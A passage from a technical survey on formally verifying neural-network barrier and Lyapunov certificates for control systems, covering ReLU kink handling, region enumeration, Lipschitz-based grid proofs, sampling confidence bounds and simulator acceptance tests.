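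$$b(x) = -1 - |x_2| - 2\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_1 + 2).$$

This function equals the previous one for $x_1 \ge -2$ and is negative for $x_1 < -2$. At the top corner, the step function now gives $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, depending on the value we chose at zero. The first component is never zero on the edge of the diamond, so the test passes at every point, including the corner, even though the set is the same and the state still leaves it.

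*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* explains that the theorem behind the usual test assumes a continuously differentiable function. Assigning a value to ReLU's derivative at the kink doesn't satisfy that assumption, because the derivative is a step function, which is discontinuous whatever value it takes there.

### The Clarke generalised Jacobian

Instead of choosing one value at a kink, we can keep all the relevant ones. The Clarke generalised Jacobian, named after the mathematician Frank Clarke, does this for any function with a local Lipschitz constant. Such a function is differentiable almost everywhere, so there are always points nearby with ordinary derivatives. For a function with one output,

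$$\partial b(x) = \mathrm{conv}\Big\{\lim_{k\to\infty} \nabla b(x_k) \;:\; x_k \to x,\ b \text{ differentiable at each } x_k\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{conv}$ means that we include all weighted averages of the limits. For $\max(0,x)$ this set is $\{0\}$ at negative $x$, $\{1\}$ at positive $x$ and the whole interval $[0,1]$ at zero. For $|x|$ at zero it is $[-1,1]$. For $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ it is $\{1\}$ everywhere, because the definition depends only on the function and not on how we write it.

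Along a trajectory of $\dot x = f(x)$, the rate of change of $b$ at almost every moment equals $p \cdot f(x)$ for some $p$ in $\partial b(x)$. If $p \cdot f(x) \ge 0$ for every such $p$ at every state, $b$ never decreases. For example, $b(x) = 1 - |x|$ meets this condition for $\dot x = -x$. The velocity at zero is 0, so every product there is 0, and the products at all other states are also nonnegative. For $\dot x = 1 - x$, the velocity at zero is 1 and the products there fill the interval from $-1$ to 1, so the condition fails. In this case $b$ does decrease along the trajectory that starts at zero, because the state moves towards 1.

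At a corner of a ReLU network, $\partial b$ consists of the weighted averages of the gradients of the regions that meet there. Because $p \cdot f$ is linear in $p$, checking those gradients is enough. At the top of the diamond they are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which require $u \ge 5$ and $u \le -5$ respectively, and no input $u$ satisfies both.

We can also use the generalised Jacobian to repair some methods that start from the step function. Suppose a verifier bounds the Lie derivative over a small box and lets each neuron that might switch there have any slope between 0 and 1. The resulting set of gradients contains $\partial b$, so the bound can support a rigorous proof. However, the bound may be loose. For example, $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is always 1, but this method allows any slope from 0 to 2.

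### Checking every region and every corner

The 2023 condition lets the controller choose its input. *Exact Verification* proves that a controller keeps the state in the set $b \ge 0$ if and only if every point on the edge of the set has a region touching it for which two things hold:

- The velocity doesn't point out of that region.
- $b$ doesn't fall, according to that region's gradient.

Inside a region, the first requirement holds automatically and the second is the ordinary barrier condition. At the top of the diamond, the right-hand region requires $u \ge 0$ to stay in it and $u \le -5$ to keep $b$ from falling. The left-hand region requires $u \le 0$ and $u \ge 5$. No $u$ satisfies both requirements in either region, so the condition correctly rejects the diamond.

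To apply the condition, the 2023 algorithm has to find all the regions that meet the edge. It divides the state space into boxes, bounds $b$ on each, and keeps the boxes where $b$ might be zero. In each remaining box, it bounds the neurons' inputs to find which neurons could switch, lists the possible patterns, and uses linear programs to discard patterns that don't reach $b = 0$. It then solves a nonlinear optimisation problem for each remaining region and each intersection of regions.

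The new method was compared with dReal and Z3, general-purpose solvers that decide whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. On a two-dimensional system, with a network that had a single layer of 20 neurons, dReal took 0.36 seconds and the new method took 0.43. With 64 neurons, the new method took 2 seconds, while dReal had not finished after three hours.

Finding the regions takes most of the time. For a three-dimensional aircraft model and a network with two layers of 64 neurons, enumerating the regions took 11,730 seconds and checking the 6,545 regions took 18 seconds. For a six-dimensional model of a spacecraft approaching a target, a network with layers of 32 neurons had 207,405 regions on the boundary of its safe set.

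### Fewer regions and cheaper checks

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for the search and the number of regions. Its verifier starts with a line between a state in the initial set and an unsafe state. The line must cross $b = 0$, which gives one region on the edge. The verifier then switches one neuron at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region exists and also meets the edge. It repeats this until it finds no new regions, so it does not need to fill the state space with boxes.

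The verifier has to prove the 2023 conditions, but it tries simpler ones first. If $b$ rises with $u = 0$ in all the regions that meet at a corner, the corner is safe. If the input has no limits and some component pushes $b$ in the same direction in all those regions, the corner is also safe, because a large enough input makes $b$ rise in all of them. This shortcut doesn't apply at the top of the diamond, where the directions are opposite. The verifier solves the full nonlinear problem only when the shortcuts fail. The theoretical guarantee holds only if it uses dReal for this step.

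The other half of SEEV changes the training by adding a penalty that discourages nearby training points close to $b = 0$ from having different activation patterns. Since a pattern consists of on-off values, which have no useful gradient, the penalty replaces each with a steep sigmoid. In the six-dimensional spacecraft problem, a network with four layers of eight neurons had over 6,000 regions on its edge without the penalty and 627 with a strong one, and it covered the same share of the safe states. However, one network for the aircraft model covered about 6% less with the penalty.

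These changes greatly reduce run times. Zhang and colleagues report that, for an eight-dimensional system and a network with four layers of 16 neurons, SEEV took 22.4 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours. In most of their tests, checking the corners added no measurable time because the shortcuts were sufficient.

### A condition that needs no separate check of corners

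If we fix the controller in advance, the velocity $f(x)$ is a known function of the state, and the condition becomes simpler. *Efficient Verification and Falsification* (2025) calls a region valid if the surface $b = 0$ cuts through its interior or covers one of its sides. It proves that the state can never leave the set if and only if, in each valid region with gradient $\bar w$,

$$\bar w^\top f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every point of the region, sides included, where } b(x) = 0.$$

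The theorem assumes that $f$ has a local Lipschitz constant and that $b$ is zero only on the edge of the set.

The corners need no condition of their own because $f$ is continuous, so an inequality that holds along an edge right up to the corner also holds at the corner. The proof expresses this with two kinds of tangent cone, which are sets of permitted directions. The Bouligand cone at a point contains the directions that lead into the set or along its edge from that point. The Clarke cone contains only those that also do so from all nearby points of the set. For example, the set where $x_1 \ge 0$ or $x_2 \ge 0$ has an inward corner at the origin. At that corner, a direction $(v_1, v_2)$ belongs to the Bouligand cone if either component is non-negative, and to the Clarke cone only if both are. Although the cones differ at the corner, a classical theorem shows that requiring $f$ to lie in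 the Bouligand cone at every point of the edge is equivalent to requiring it to lie in the Clarke cone at every point. The 2023 paper used the Bouligand cone and had to check the intersections. Ten regions meeting at a point have 1,023 possible combinations, whereas the Clarke cone requires at most ten checks.

The enumeration is similar to SEEV's. The algorithm repeatedly halves a line segment between a safe and an unsafe point until it finds a valid region, then moves across the sides that meet $b = 0$ to find the others. It finds every valid region only if the boundary of the set is connected.

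For each region, a solver then looks for the smallest value of $\bar w^\top f$. Any negative value it finds disproves the certificate, even if it is not the minimum. If the solver finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. When $f$ is not a polynomial, dReal's answer may be correct only up to a numerical tolerance, which makes the result inconclusive.

The experiments cover 24 certificates in two to six dimensions. The 2025 method proved 17 and disproved 7. The 2023 method proved 5, and on the others it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Where both finished, the 2025 method was faster in all but one case. The comparison doesn't include SEEV.

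When the controller is fixed, a valid barrier may fail even though it would work with another controller. *Exact Verification* describes an aircraft barrier that dReal rejected because, at one state, the planned steering made $b$ fall at a rate of 1.30. With no steering, $b$ would have risen slightly there. A controller that used the barrier to decide when to depart from the plan would have been safe.

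The following run times come from different systems and computers, so they show how the cost grows and don't rank the methods:

| Method | State dimensions | Hidden layers | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* | 2 | 2 of 512 neurons | 620 s |
| | 3 | 2 of 64 | 11,749 s |
| | 8 | 1 of 16 | 35 s |
| Zhang and colleagues (SEEV) | 2 | 2 of 512 | 3.3 s |
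| | 6 | 4 of 8 | 60 s |
| | 8 | 4 of 16 | 22 s |
| *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* | 2 | 2 of 96 | 774 s (disproved) |
| | 3 | 2 of 96 | 19,686 s (proved) |
| | 6 | 2 of 12 | 31,113 s (disproved) |

All of these networks are small by the standards of modern machine learning, and no system has more than eight dimensions.

### Noise at a kink

With noise, checking every region is no longer enough, as the Brownian-motion example with $\max(0,x)$ showed. Tanaka's formula, which supplied the missing local-time term there, also works for a whole network. Take one hidden layer,

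$$B(x) = c + \sum_j v_j \max(0, \omega_j), \qquad \omega_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j.$$

Each $\omega_j$ is a random process driven by the state, and Tanaka's formula applies to it as it does to Brownian motion. Adding up the neurons gives

$$dB = \sum_j v_j\,\mathbf{1}(\omega_j > 0)\,d\omega_j + \tfrac12 \sum_j v_j\,dL^j.$$

A check of each region covers the first sum, which is the current region's gradient times the movement of the state. The second sum contains the local times at zero, weighted by the square of the noise strength. $L^j$ never decreases, and it increases only while the state is at the kink of neuron $j$.

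The sign of $v_j$ therefore determines whether a kink is harmful. Suppose $B$ is high on the unsafe states and must not rise on average. If $v_j$ is negative, the neuron bends $B$ downwards, and we can safely ignore its local time because it can only lower $B$. A positive $v_j$ bends $B$ upwards, so the local time raises $B$. Starting from the kink, this adds an amount of order $\sqrt t$ in a short time $t$, as in the Brownian example, and the drift's contribution of order $t$ is too small to cancel it. In deeper networks, a neuron's input already has kinks, so we have to apply the formula layer by layer, and a later weight can reverse the sign of an earlier kink.

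In a 2025 paper on stochastic barrier functions, Zhang and colleagues use Tanaka's formula to derive safety conditions for ReLU networks that are sufficient but not necessary. They use the networks' piecewise linearity to write the conditions as nonlinear programs, and they run the verifier inside the training loop. They test both smooth and ReLU barriers on an inverted pendulum, a standard two-dimensional benchmark called Darboux, and a unicycle model. Both kinds gave verified results and covered more of the safe states than an earlier method that trained without a verifier in the loop.

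A certificate that is low in the middle and high on the unsafe states around it must bend upwards somewhere, and a ReLU network can bend only at its kinks. A proof with such a network must therefore bound the local time at the kinks over the whole period. This is easy for Brownian motion. Suppose the state starts at 0 and every state with $|x| \ge 1$ is unsafe. With $B(x) = |x|$, the expected value of $B$ when the process first reaches an unsafe state or the deadline $T$, whichever comes first, equals the expected local time up to that moment. This is at most $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state by the deadline has the same bound. The smooth function $x^2$ has generator 1 everywhere and gives the bound $T$. For $T = 0.01$, the smooth certificate is much better, with a bound of 1% compared with 8% for $|x|$. For $T = 1$, $|x|$ gives 80% and $x^2$ gives 100%, while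 the true probability is about 63%.

So a ReLU certificate can work even when it bends the wrong way. But the expected local time depends on how likely the state is to be near the kink at each moment, which has no simple formula for most systems. Computing the generator of a smooth certificate at a given state requires only the drift, the noise strength and the network's derivatives there. This is the strongest reason to prefer smooth networks for noisy systems.

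Deterministic Lyapunov and barrier conditions don't require a smooth network. A verifier can check them on a ReLU network if it can list the network's linear regions, though it must treat the kinks between regions more carefully. ReLU has an advantage here, since Zhang and colleagues describe exact verification of barrier functions with other activations as an open problem. The advantage disappears when there are too many regions to list.

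## How do finitely many checks become a guarantee?

A verifier can evaluate a network at a finite set of points and use a Lipschitz constant to extend each result to nearby inputs. This works for ReLU networks and also for smooth networks, which have no linear pieces to check one by one. The number of points needed grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions.

### The covering argument

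Suppose we want to prove that $g(x) \le 0$ on a region $X$. We choose points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ in $X$ and let $r$ be their covering radius, so that every point of $X$ lies within $r$ of at least one of them. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on $X$ and

$$g(x_i) \le -Lr \quad \text{for every } i,$$

then $g(x) \le 0$ everywhere in $X$. To prove this, take any $x$ in $X$ and a checked point $x_i$ within $r$ of it. Then

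$$g(x) \le g(x_i) + L\,\|x - x_i\| \le -Lr + Lr = 0.$$

The required margin $Lr$ cannot be reduced if we know only $L$ and the checked values. Suppose every check returned $-m$, with $m$ smaller than $Lr$. The function "$-m$ plus $L$ times the distance to the nearest checked point" has the same checked values and Lipschitz constant $L$, but it is positive at the point farthest from the checked points.

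For example, let $X$ be the box $[-1,1]^n$, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose that $L = 5$ and every check finds $g \le -0.1$. The guarantee then holds if the covering radius is at most $0.1/5 = 0.02$. At that radius, each point covers a cube with sides of 0.04, so a grid needs 50 points along each axis.

| Inputs | Points | Time at a million checks per second |
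|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 hours |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 1.2 years |

Rearranging the points can't reduce their number below $50^n$, because the box has volume $2^n$ and each point covers a volume of $0.04^n$.

With a different norm, the number of grid points changes but still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For Euclidean distance, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) uses a grid with spacing $2r/\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs. With radius $r = 0.02$ and six inputs, this gives 123 points per axis and about $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ in total. However, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant may be smaller than 5, which would allow a larger radius.

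In the worked example, the number of points per axis is $L$ divided by the margin. With six inputs, halving $L$ therefore cuts the total number of points by a factor of 64, which is why a tight Lipschitz constant is valuable. Multiplying $g$ by 10 does not change the number of points, because the margin and $L$ both grow tenfold.

A typical training set is also too sparse to prove much. Dawson and colleagues trained a barrier function for a spacecraft with six state variables on 100,000 sampled states. That many points in the box $[-1,1]^6$ leave a covering radius of at least 0.147, however we place them. With $L = 5$, the proof would need a margin of at least 0.73. Dawson and colleagues describe zero training loss as only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid.

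The argument also fails wherever the inequality has no margin. The rate of change of a Lyapunov function is zero at the target and close to zero around it, so no finite grid can prove a strict decrease all the way to the target. This is one reason to exclude a small ball around the target from the check.

### Fewer points where the margin is larger

A uniform grid has to be fine enough for the point with the smallest margin. But if $g(x_i) = -m_i$, the check at $x_i$ covers a radius of $m_i/L$, so points with larger margins can be farther apart. A verifier can therefore start with large cells and split only those whose margin is too small to cover the whole cell.

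*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) refines a grid in this way. If $g(x_i)$ is positive, the certificate fails at $x_i$ and smaller cells can't help, so the verifier returns that point as a counterexample. If $g(x_i)$ lies between $-Lr$ and zero, the verifier splits the cell, and the new cells are smaller the further $g(x_i)$ is above $-Lr$. Cells that have passed need no further checks.

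Mulagaleti and Del Prete work out the spacing in advance for barrier functions in discrete time. The system moves from $x$ to $f(x)$ in one step, and the safe set is $h \le 0$. Far inside that set, $h$ can rise considerably in one step without the state leaving, so the points there can be sparse. Suppose that every sample satisfies

$$h(f(x)) \le (1-\alpha)h(x) - \delta,$$

and we want to prove the weaker inequality $h(f(x)) \le (1-\bar\alpha)h(x)$ everywhere, where $\bar\alpha$ is between $\alpha$ and 1. Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the safe set into bands according to the value of $h$. In a band where $h$ is at most $\gamma \le 0$, they allow a covering radius of

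$$\frac{\delta + (\bar\alpha - \alpha)|\gamma|}{L_h L_f + (1-\bar\alpha)L_h}.$$

The numerator is the available margin, which grows with the depth $|\gamma|$. The denominator is a Lipschitz constant of $h(f(x)) - (1-\bar\alpha)h(x)$.

The test uses a two-dimensional system and a small tanh network. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\bar\alpha = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula allows a radius of about 0.003 near the edge of the safe set and about 0.06 where $h = -1$. Using 32 bands instead of one reduced the number of samples from 2.79 million to 274,000. The smallest radius still applies near the edge, so banding does not remove the exponential growth in the number of samples.

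Training can produce the margin that verification requires. An ordinary training loss penalises $\max(g, 0)$ at each sampled point, so it stops lowering $g$ once $g$ reaches zero. Badings and colleagues use a penalty of the form $\max(g + Lr + \varepsilon, 0)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small extra allowance. This penalty is zero only if $g$ is below zero by at least $Lr + \varepsilon$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce the loss by lowering either $g$ or $L$. The verifier then checks the trained network on a grid and returns any counterexamples for further training.

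### Random systems in discrete time

The covering argument also works for systems with noise. Badings and colleagues consider

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), \omega_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a neural network that chooses the action, and $\omega_t$ is random noise from a bounded set. They want to prove that, from every starting state, the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least $\rho$.

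Their starting point is an existing kind of certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. This is a positive function $V$ with three properties:

- $V$ is at most 1 on the starting states.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ on the unsafe states.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, its expected value falls by at least some fixed $\epsilon > 0$ in each step.

The $\alpha/\beta$ bound for continuous time also applies here, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/(1-\rho)$, so the system enters the unsafe set before the target with probability at most $1-\rho$. The system also can't stay outside both sets forever, because $V$ is positive and can't keep falling by $\epsilon$.

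The grid check needs a Lipschitz constant for the expected next value of $V$. If the state moves by a distance $d$, the action changes by at most $L_\pi d$. For the same noise, the next state then changes by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)d$, and $V$ by at most $Kd$, where

$$K = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1).$$

Averaging over the noise can't increase this bound. If every state in a cell lies within $\tau$ of its centre $\tilde x$, it is therefore enough to check that

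$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde x, \pi(\tilde x), \omega))\big] < V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde x) - \tau K,$$

where $V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde x)$ is a lower bound on $V$ over the whole cell.

The verifier also bounds the expected value instead of estimating it from samples. It divides the possible noise into small cells, finds an upper bound on $V$ in each, and adds up those bounds weighted by the cells' probabilities. The sum is at least as large as the true expectation, so a successful check is a proof.

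### Taking the logarithm of the certificate

This check takes a great deal of computation when the required probability $\rho$ is high. If $\rho = 0.999999$, the certificate must rise from at most 1 on the starting states to at least a million on the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance $D$ apart, $L_V$ is then at least $999{,}999/D$.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. This logarithm, which we now call $V$, has to rise only from 0 to $\log(1/(1-\rho))$, or about 13.8 for $\rho = 0.999999$. The decrease condition becomes

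$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x_{t+1})}\big] \le V(x_t) - \epsilon.$$

This condition is stricter than requiring the average of $V$ to fall, because the left-hand side is at least $\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})]$ by Jensen's inequality. It gives heavy weight to occasional large increases in $V$.

Since $e^V$ is a certificate of the original kind, taking the logarithm doesn't directly remove the steepness. The gain comes from using the Lipschitz constant before taking the exponential. Moving from the centre of a cell to another state in it raises the next value of $V$ by at most $\tau K$, so it multiplies $e^V$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$. This factor comes out of the expectation, and the check becomes

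$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(f(\tilde x, \pi(\tilde x), \omega))}\big] < V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde x) - \tau K.$$

The required margin is now a percentage of the certificate's local value. A check with one Lipschitz constant for $e^V$ would require the same absolute margin everywhere, set by the steepest part of $e^V$.

For example, take $\rho = 0.9999$, $K = 20$, $\tau = 0.001$ and a state where $V_{\mathrm{LB}} = 5$, so that $e^V$ is about 148.4. The logarithmic check requires the expected next value of $e^V$ to be below $e^{4.98}$, or about 145.5. With the single constant $K/(1-\rho) = 200{,}000$, the limit would be $148.4 - 200{,}000 \times 0.001 = -51.6$, which a positive function can never meet. Raising the limit to 145.5 would require cells about 68 times smaller in each direction, or about 4,600 times as many points on a two-dimensional grid.

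The paper's other improvement is a smaller bound on $L_V$ and $L_\pi$. A common method multiplies one bound per layer, which can exaggerate the effect of neurons that later layers barely use. Consider a ReLU network with weights

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and measure distance by the total change in all inputs. Raising the first input by 1 changes the two hidden neurons by up to 4 and 1, a total of 5. The largest output weight is 2, so the product is $5 \times 2 = 10$. But the neuron that changes by 4 has an output weight of only 1. Weighting each neuron separately gives $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 6$. The paper does this for every layer, working backwards from the output.

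The weighted bound still does not account for cancellation between positive and negative effects. Writing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$ captures some of this cancellation. The linear half of the network has weights $A_2A_1 = (2, 1)$, so its constant is 2. Averaging this with the 6 for the other half gives 4, which is the smallest possible constant for this network. The same split works for tanh and softplus because their slopes lie between 0 and 1, so $2\sigma(x) - x$ has a slope between $-1$ and 1.

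Badings and colleagues tested both improvements on networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They ran each problem ten times with a limit of 30 minutes and counted a problem as failed if three or more runs didn't finish. The table shows the highest probability that each method proved and the average time it took.

| Problem | State dimensions | Ordinary certificate and simple constants | Logarithmic certificate and tighter constants |
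|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% (454 s) |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% (400 s) |

The logarithm seems to matter more when the required probability is high. On the pendulum, the logarithm alone was enough to prove 99.9999% in 218 seconds, while the tighter constants alone reached only 90%. On the harder linear problem, which needed both, the logarithm alone reached 99% and the tighter constants alone proved nothing.

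Higher dimensions remain difficult. In a preliminary test with four state variables, the method proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. It also worked in most cases with policies from four other training algorithms, although no single choice of settings suited every problem. Because the method adjusts the policy during training, the proof applies to the final policy, not the one supplied at the start.

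### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A grid takes much less computation if the proof concerns only a small part of the state space. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this when a new obstacle appears after a system is deployed. The old barrier certificate doesn't include the obstacle in the unsafe region, but most of the certificate may still be valid, so they keep it everywhere except in a box around the obstacle.

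Inside the box, they reuse all but the last layer of an existing certificate:

$$B(x) = w^\top \phi(T(x)).$$

$T$ maps the box onto the region of the earlier certificate, $\phi$ is the output of the reused layers, and $w$ contains the new weights. $B$ must be at most zero where the system enters the box and positive on the obstacle. After each step, $B$ must also be at most $\lambda'$ times its previous value, for a constant $\lambda'$ between 0 and 1.

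With the policy fixed, each of these conditions is linear in $w$ at any given state. Lv and colleagues impose them at the points of a grid, with margins that depend on the grid spacing and the Lipschitz constants. A linear program can then find $w$. They also limit the total size of $w$, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of every candidate certificate, so the margins can be computed before the solver chooses $w$.

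If the linear program has no solution, the method also adjusts the policy. As a last resort, it retrains both networks inside the box. It then checks the states where the system enters and leaves the box, because the two certificates must fit together there.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four test problems, and their method restored the proof every time. After the first repair, the linear program was usually enough. The average time per obstacle ranged from 11 to 85 seconds across the four problems. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. Lv and colleagues also report that local repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining from scratch, but that average covers only the three cases in which retraining finished within two hours. The speed-ups in those cases ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times.

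The size of the box matters. In two of the problems, a box 40% smaller than the default left too little room for a valid repair, while one 20% larger forced the method to adjust the policy.

### What random samples can promise

A grid with a known covering radius gives a proof. Random samples give a statement with a confidence level, because every sample might happen to miss the same violation. Suppose $g$ is fixed and violates the condition on a share $p$ of the region. The probability that $N$ independent, uniformly random points all miss the violation is

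$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

If all $N$ sampled points pass, then with confidence $1-\theta$ the fraction $p$ of the region that violates the property is at most $\ln(1/\theta)/N$. With 100,000 points and 99% confidence, this limit is 0.0046% of the region. The bound needs no Lipschitz constant and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it doesn't show where any remaining violations are.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete combine random samples with a Lipschitz constant to get a statement about every state. If the states that lack the required margin occupy a very small volume, they can't contain a ball of radius $r$. Each of them should then lie within $r$ of a state that has the margin, and the covering argument does the rest. Their condition on the number of samples $N$ in a band $C$ is

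$$\left(\frac{\kappa\,\mathrm{vol}(C)}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal B)}\right)^{1/n} \le r, \qquad \kappa = \frac{7\ln(2/\theta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the unit ball. With $q$ bands, the overall confidence is at least $(1-\theta)^q$.

For the box with $L = 5$ and a margin of 0.1, this formula requires about 31,000 points in two dimensions and $1.9 \times 10^{11}$ in six, at 99% confidence. That is 12 times as many as the grid needs, for a weaker result. The formula also assumes that the ball around each point lies entirely inside the box. At a corner, only $1/2^n$ of the ball does, so covering the corners takes up to 64 times as many samples in six dimensions. A grid is better when we can choose the points. Random samples are more useful when the region has an awkward shape or the data come from a running system, although successive states of one trajectory aren't independent.

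A confidence level of 99% means that, over repeated draws of the samples, a false property would pass the sampling procedure at most 1% of the time. The 99.9999% probability that Badings and colleagues prove is different because it concerns the noise that will affect the system, and the grid check establishes it with certainty.

This assumes that we fix the certificate before drawing the test points. If the certificate was fitted to those points during training, passing the checks there is much weaker evidence. Compression and scenario methods account for this fitting, so they can use training points as evidence.

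A compression method needs to know that some $k$ of the $N$ training points would have produced the same certificate on their own. For any particular choice of $k$ points, the other $N-k$ act as a fresh test, which a certificate with a violating share above $p$ passes with probability at most $(1-p)^{N-k}$. Adding up the possible choices, the probability that we accept such a certificate is at most

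$$\binom{N}{k}(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

With $N = 100{,}000$, $k = 50$ and 99% confidence, this limits the violating share to 0.43%, about 90 times the limit for fresh samples.

The scenario approach applies when training is a convex optimisation problem with one constraint per sampled state. With $d$ unknowns, the solution normally depends on at most $d$ of the constraints, so the bound above holds with $k = d$. Although training a whole network isn't a convex problem, the last-layer repair of Lv and colleagues is, so it could have used random states and a scenario bound instead of a grid and Lipschitz margins.

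Both methods guarantee that a new state, drawn in the same way as the samples, will satisfy the condition with high probability. Neither guarantees that every state will satisfy it or that a trajectory will stay safe. A trajectory visits many states, and even if each one followed the sampling distribution, a violating share of 0.0046% would allow up to a 4.6% chance of a violation in 1,000 steps. A controller may also steer the system towards states that the samples rarely reach.

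### When the system itself is unknown

The constants above include $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant of the system. We can usually bound it from the equations of motion, but if we have only measurements or a simulator we can't inspect, we must assume or estimate a value. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest sampling pairs of states and taking the steepest slope between any pair. As they acknowledge, this can only underestimate $L_f$, so a certificate based on such an estimate isn't a complete proof.

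*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how an incomplete sample can mislead us. It studies simulators that language models write as code and that a planner uses to choose actions. A simulator $\hat f$ passes the acceptance test if it agrees with the real system $f$ within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on a sample of recorded steps.

If $f$ and $\hat f$ both have Lipschitz constant $L$ and the sample has covering radius $\rho$, passing the test limits the error everywhere. For any input $z$ (a state and an action) and a sampled input $\tilde z$ within $\rho$ of it,

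$$\|f(z) - \hat f(z)\| \le \|f(z) - f(\tilde z)\| + \|f(\tilde z) - \hat f(\tilde z)\| + \|\hat f(\tilde z) - \hat f(z)\| \le \varepsilon + 2L\rho.$$

Aguilar Martín proves the same relation in reverse. If the simulator and the real system differ by $\eta$ at some input, they must differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at every input within $(\eta-\varepsilon)/(2L)$ of it. With $L = 5$, $\rho = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the error is at most $\varepsilon + 2L\rho = 0.201$. We could then check a certificate $V$ on the simulator and apply it to the real system, as long as we add $L_V(\varepsilon + 2L\rho)$ to the required margin.

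One of his test systems is a cart on a track with a wall. If the next position would lie beyond the wall, the cart stops at the wall and its speed drops to zero. Two almost identical states can therefore lead to very different speeds if the cart hits the wall from only one of them. Because of this jump, the system has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the bound $\varepsilon + 2L\rho$ doesn't apply. A simulator that omits the wall can be exactly right at every step where the cart doesn't hit it.

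The acceptance test uses runs with random actions, which seldom reach the wall. In one version, only 1.14% of runs touch it, so the probability that all 40 runs miss it is $(1 - 0.0114)^{40}$, or about 63%. But a planner that relies on the faulty simulator drives the cart straight at the wall, because there is a large reward beyond it. In that version, the planner got stuck at the wall in all 20 test episodes and earned an average return of 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with the true system.

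Estimating $L_f$ from the same data wouldn't reveal the problem. Away from the wall, the cart's next speed is $0.97v + 0.3a$ and its next position is $x + 0.097v + 0.03a$, where $a$ is the action. If we measure distance by the largest change in $x$, $v$ or $a$, this part of the system has Lipschitz constant 1.27, so no pair of sampled steps that misses the wall can give a slope above 1.27.

A wall that slowed the cart over a short distance would have a finite but very large Lipschitz constant. The wall's error is 4.2, and confining an error of that size to a volume of one millionth in the three-dimensional space of states and actions would require $L$ to be at least about 420.

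With a chosen level of confidence, the acceptance test rules out an error as large as the one the wall causes, if the system and simulator have Lipschitz constants of at most 5.77. This applies only in the region that the random runs cover well. The estimate of 1.27 is below that limit, so relying on it would lead us to conclude wrongly that no wall could be there. Only 1.9% of the states and actions that the misled planner considers lie in that region. The Lipschitz constant of an unknown system therefore has to come from knowledge of its physics, such as whether it can hit anything, and the sample has to cover the states that the controller will use.

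## How is a Lipschitz constant of a network bounded?

A Lipschitz constant is easier to bound for a trained network than for an unknown system, because we can derive the bound from the network's weights. The simplest bound takes little computation but can be far too large. In a grid proof with six inputs, a constant ten times too large requires a million times as many points.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

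Suppose $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant $L_1$ and $\psi$ has Lipschitz constant $L_2$. Then

$$\|\psi(\varphi(u)) - \psi(\varphi(v))\| \le L_2\,\|\varphi(u) - \varphi(v)\| \le L_2 L_1\,\|u - v\|,$$

so $L_1L_2$ is a Lipschitz constant of the two functions applied in turn. A network is a chain of such functions. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ has Euclidean constant $\|W\|_2$, the spectral norm of $W$, and adding a bias changes no distances. Tanh and ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1, so applying them to each component can't increase a distance. For a network with $\ell$ layers, this gives

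$$L \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_\ell\|_2.$$

This bound is sound, but it assumes that each layer stretches its input in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Consider the two-layer network

$$f(x) = 0.1\tanh(10x_1) + 10\tanh(0.1x_2).$$

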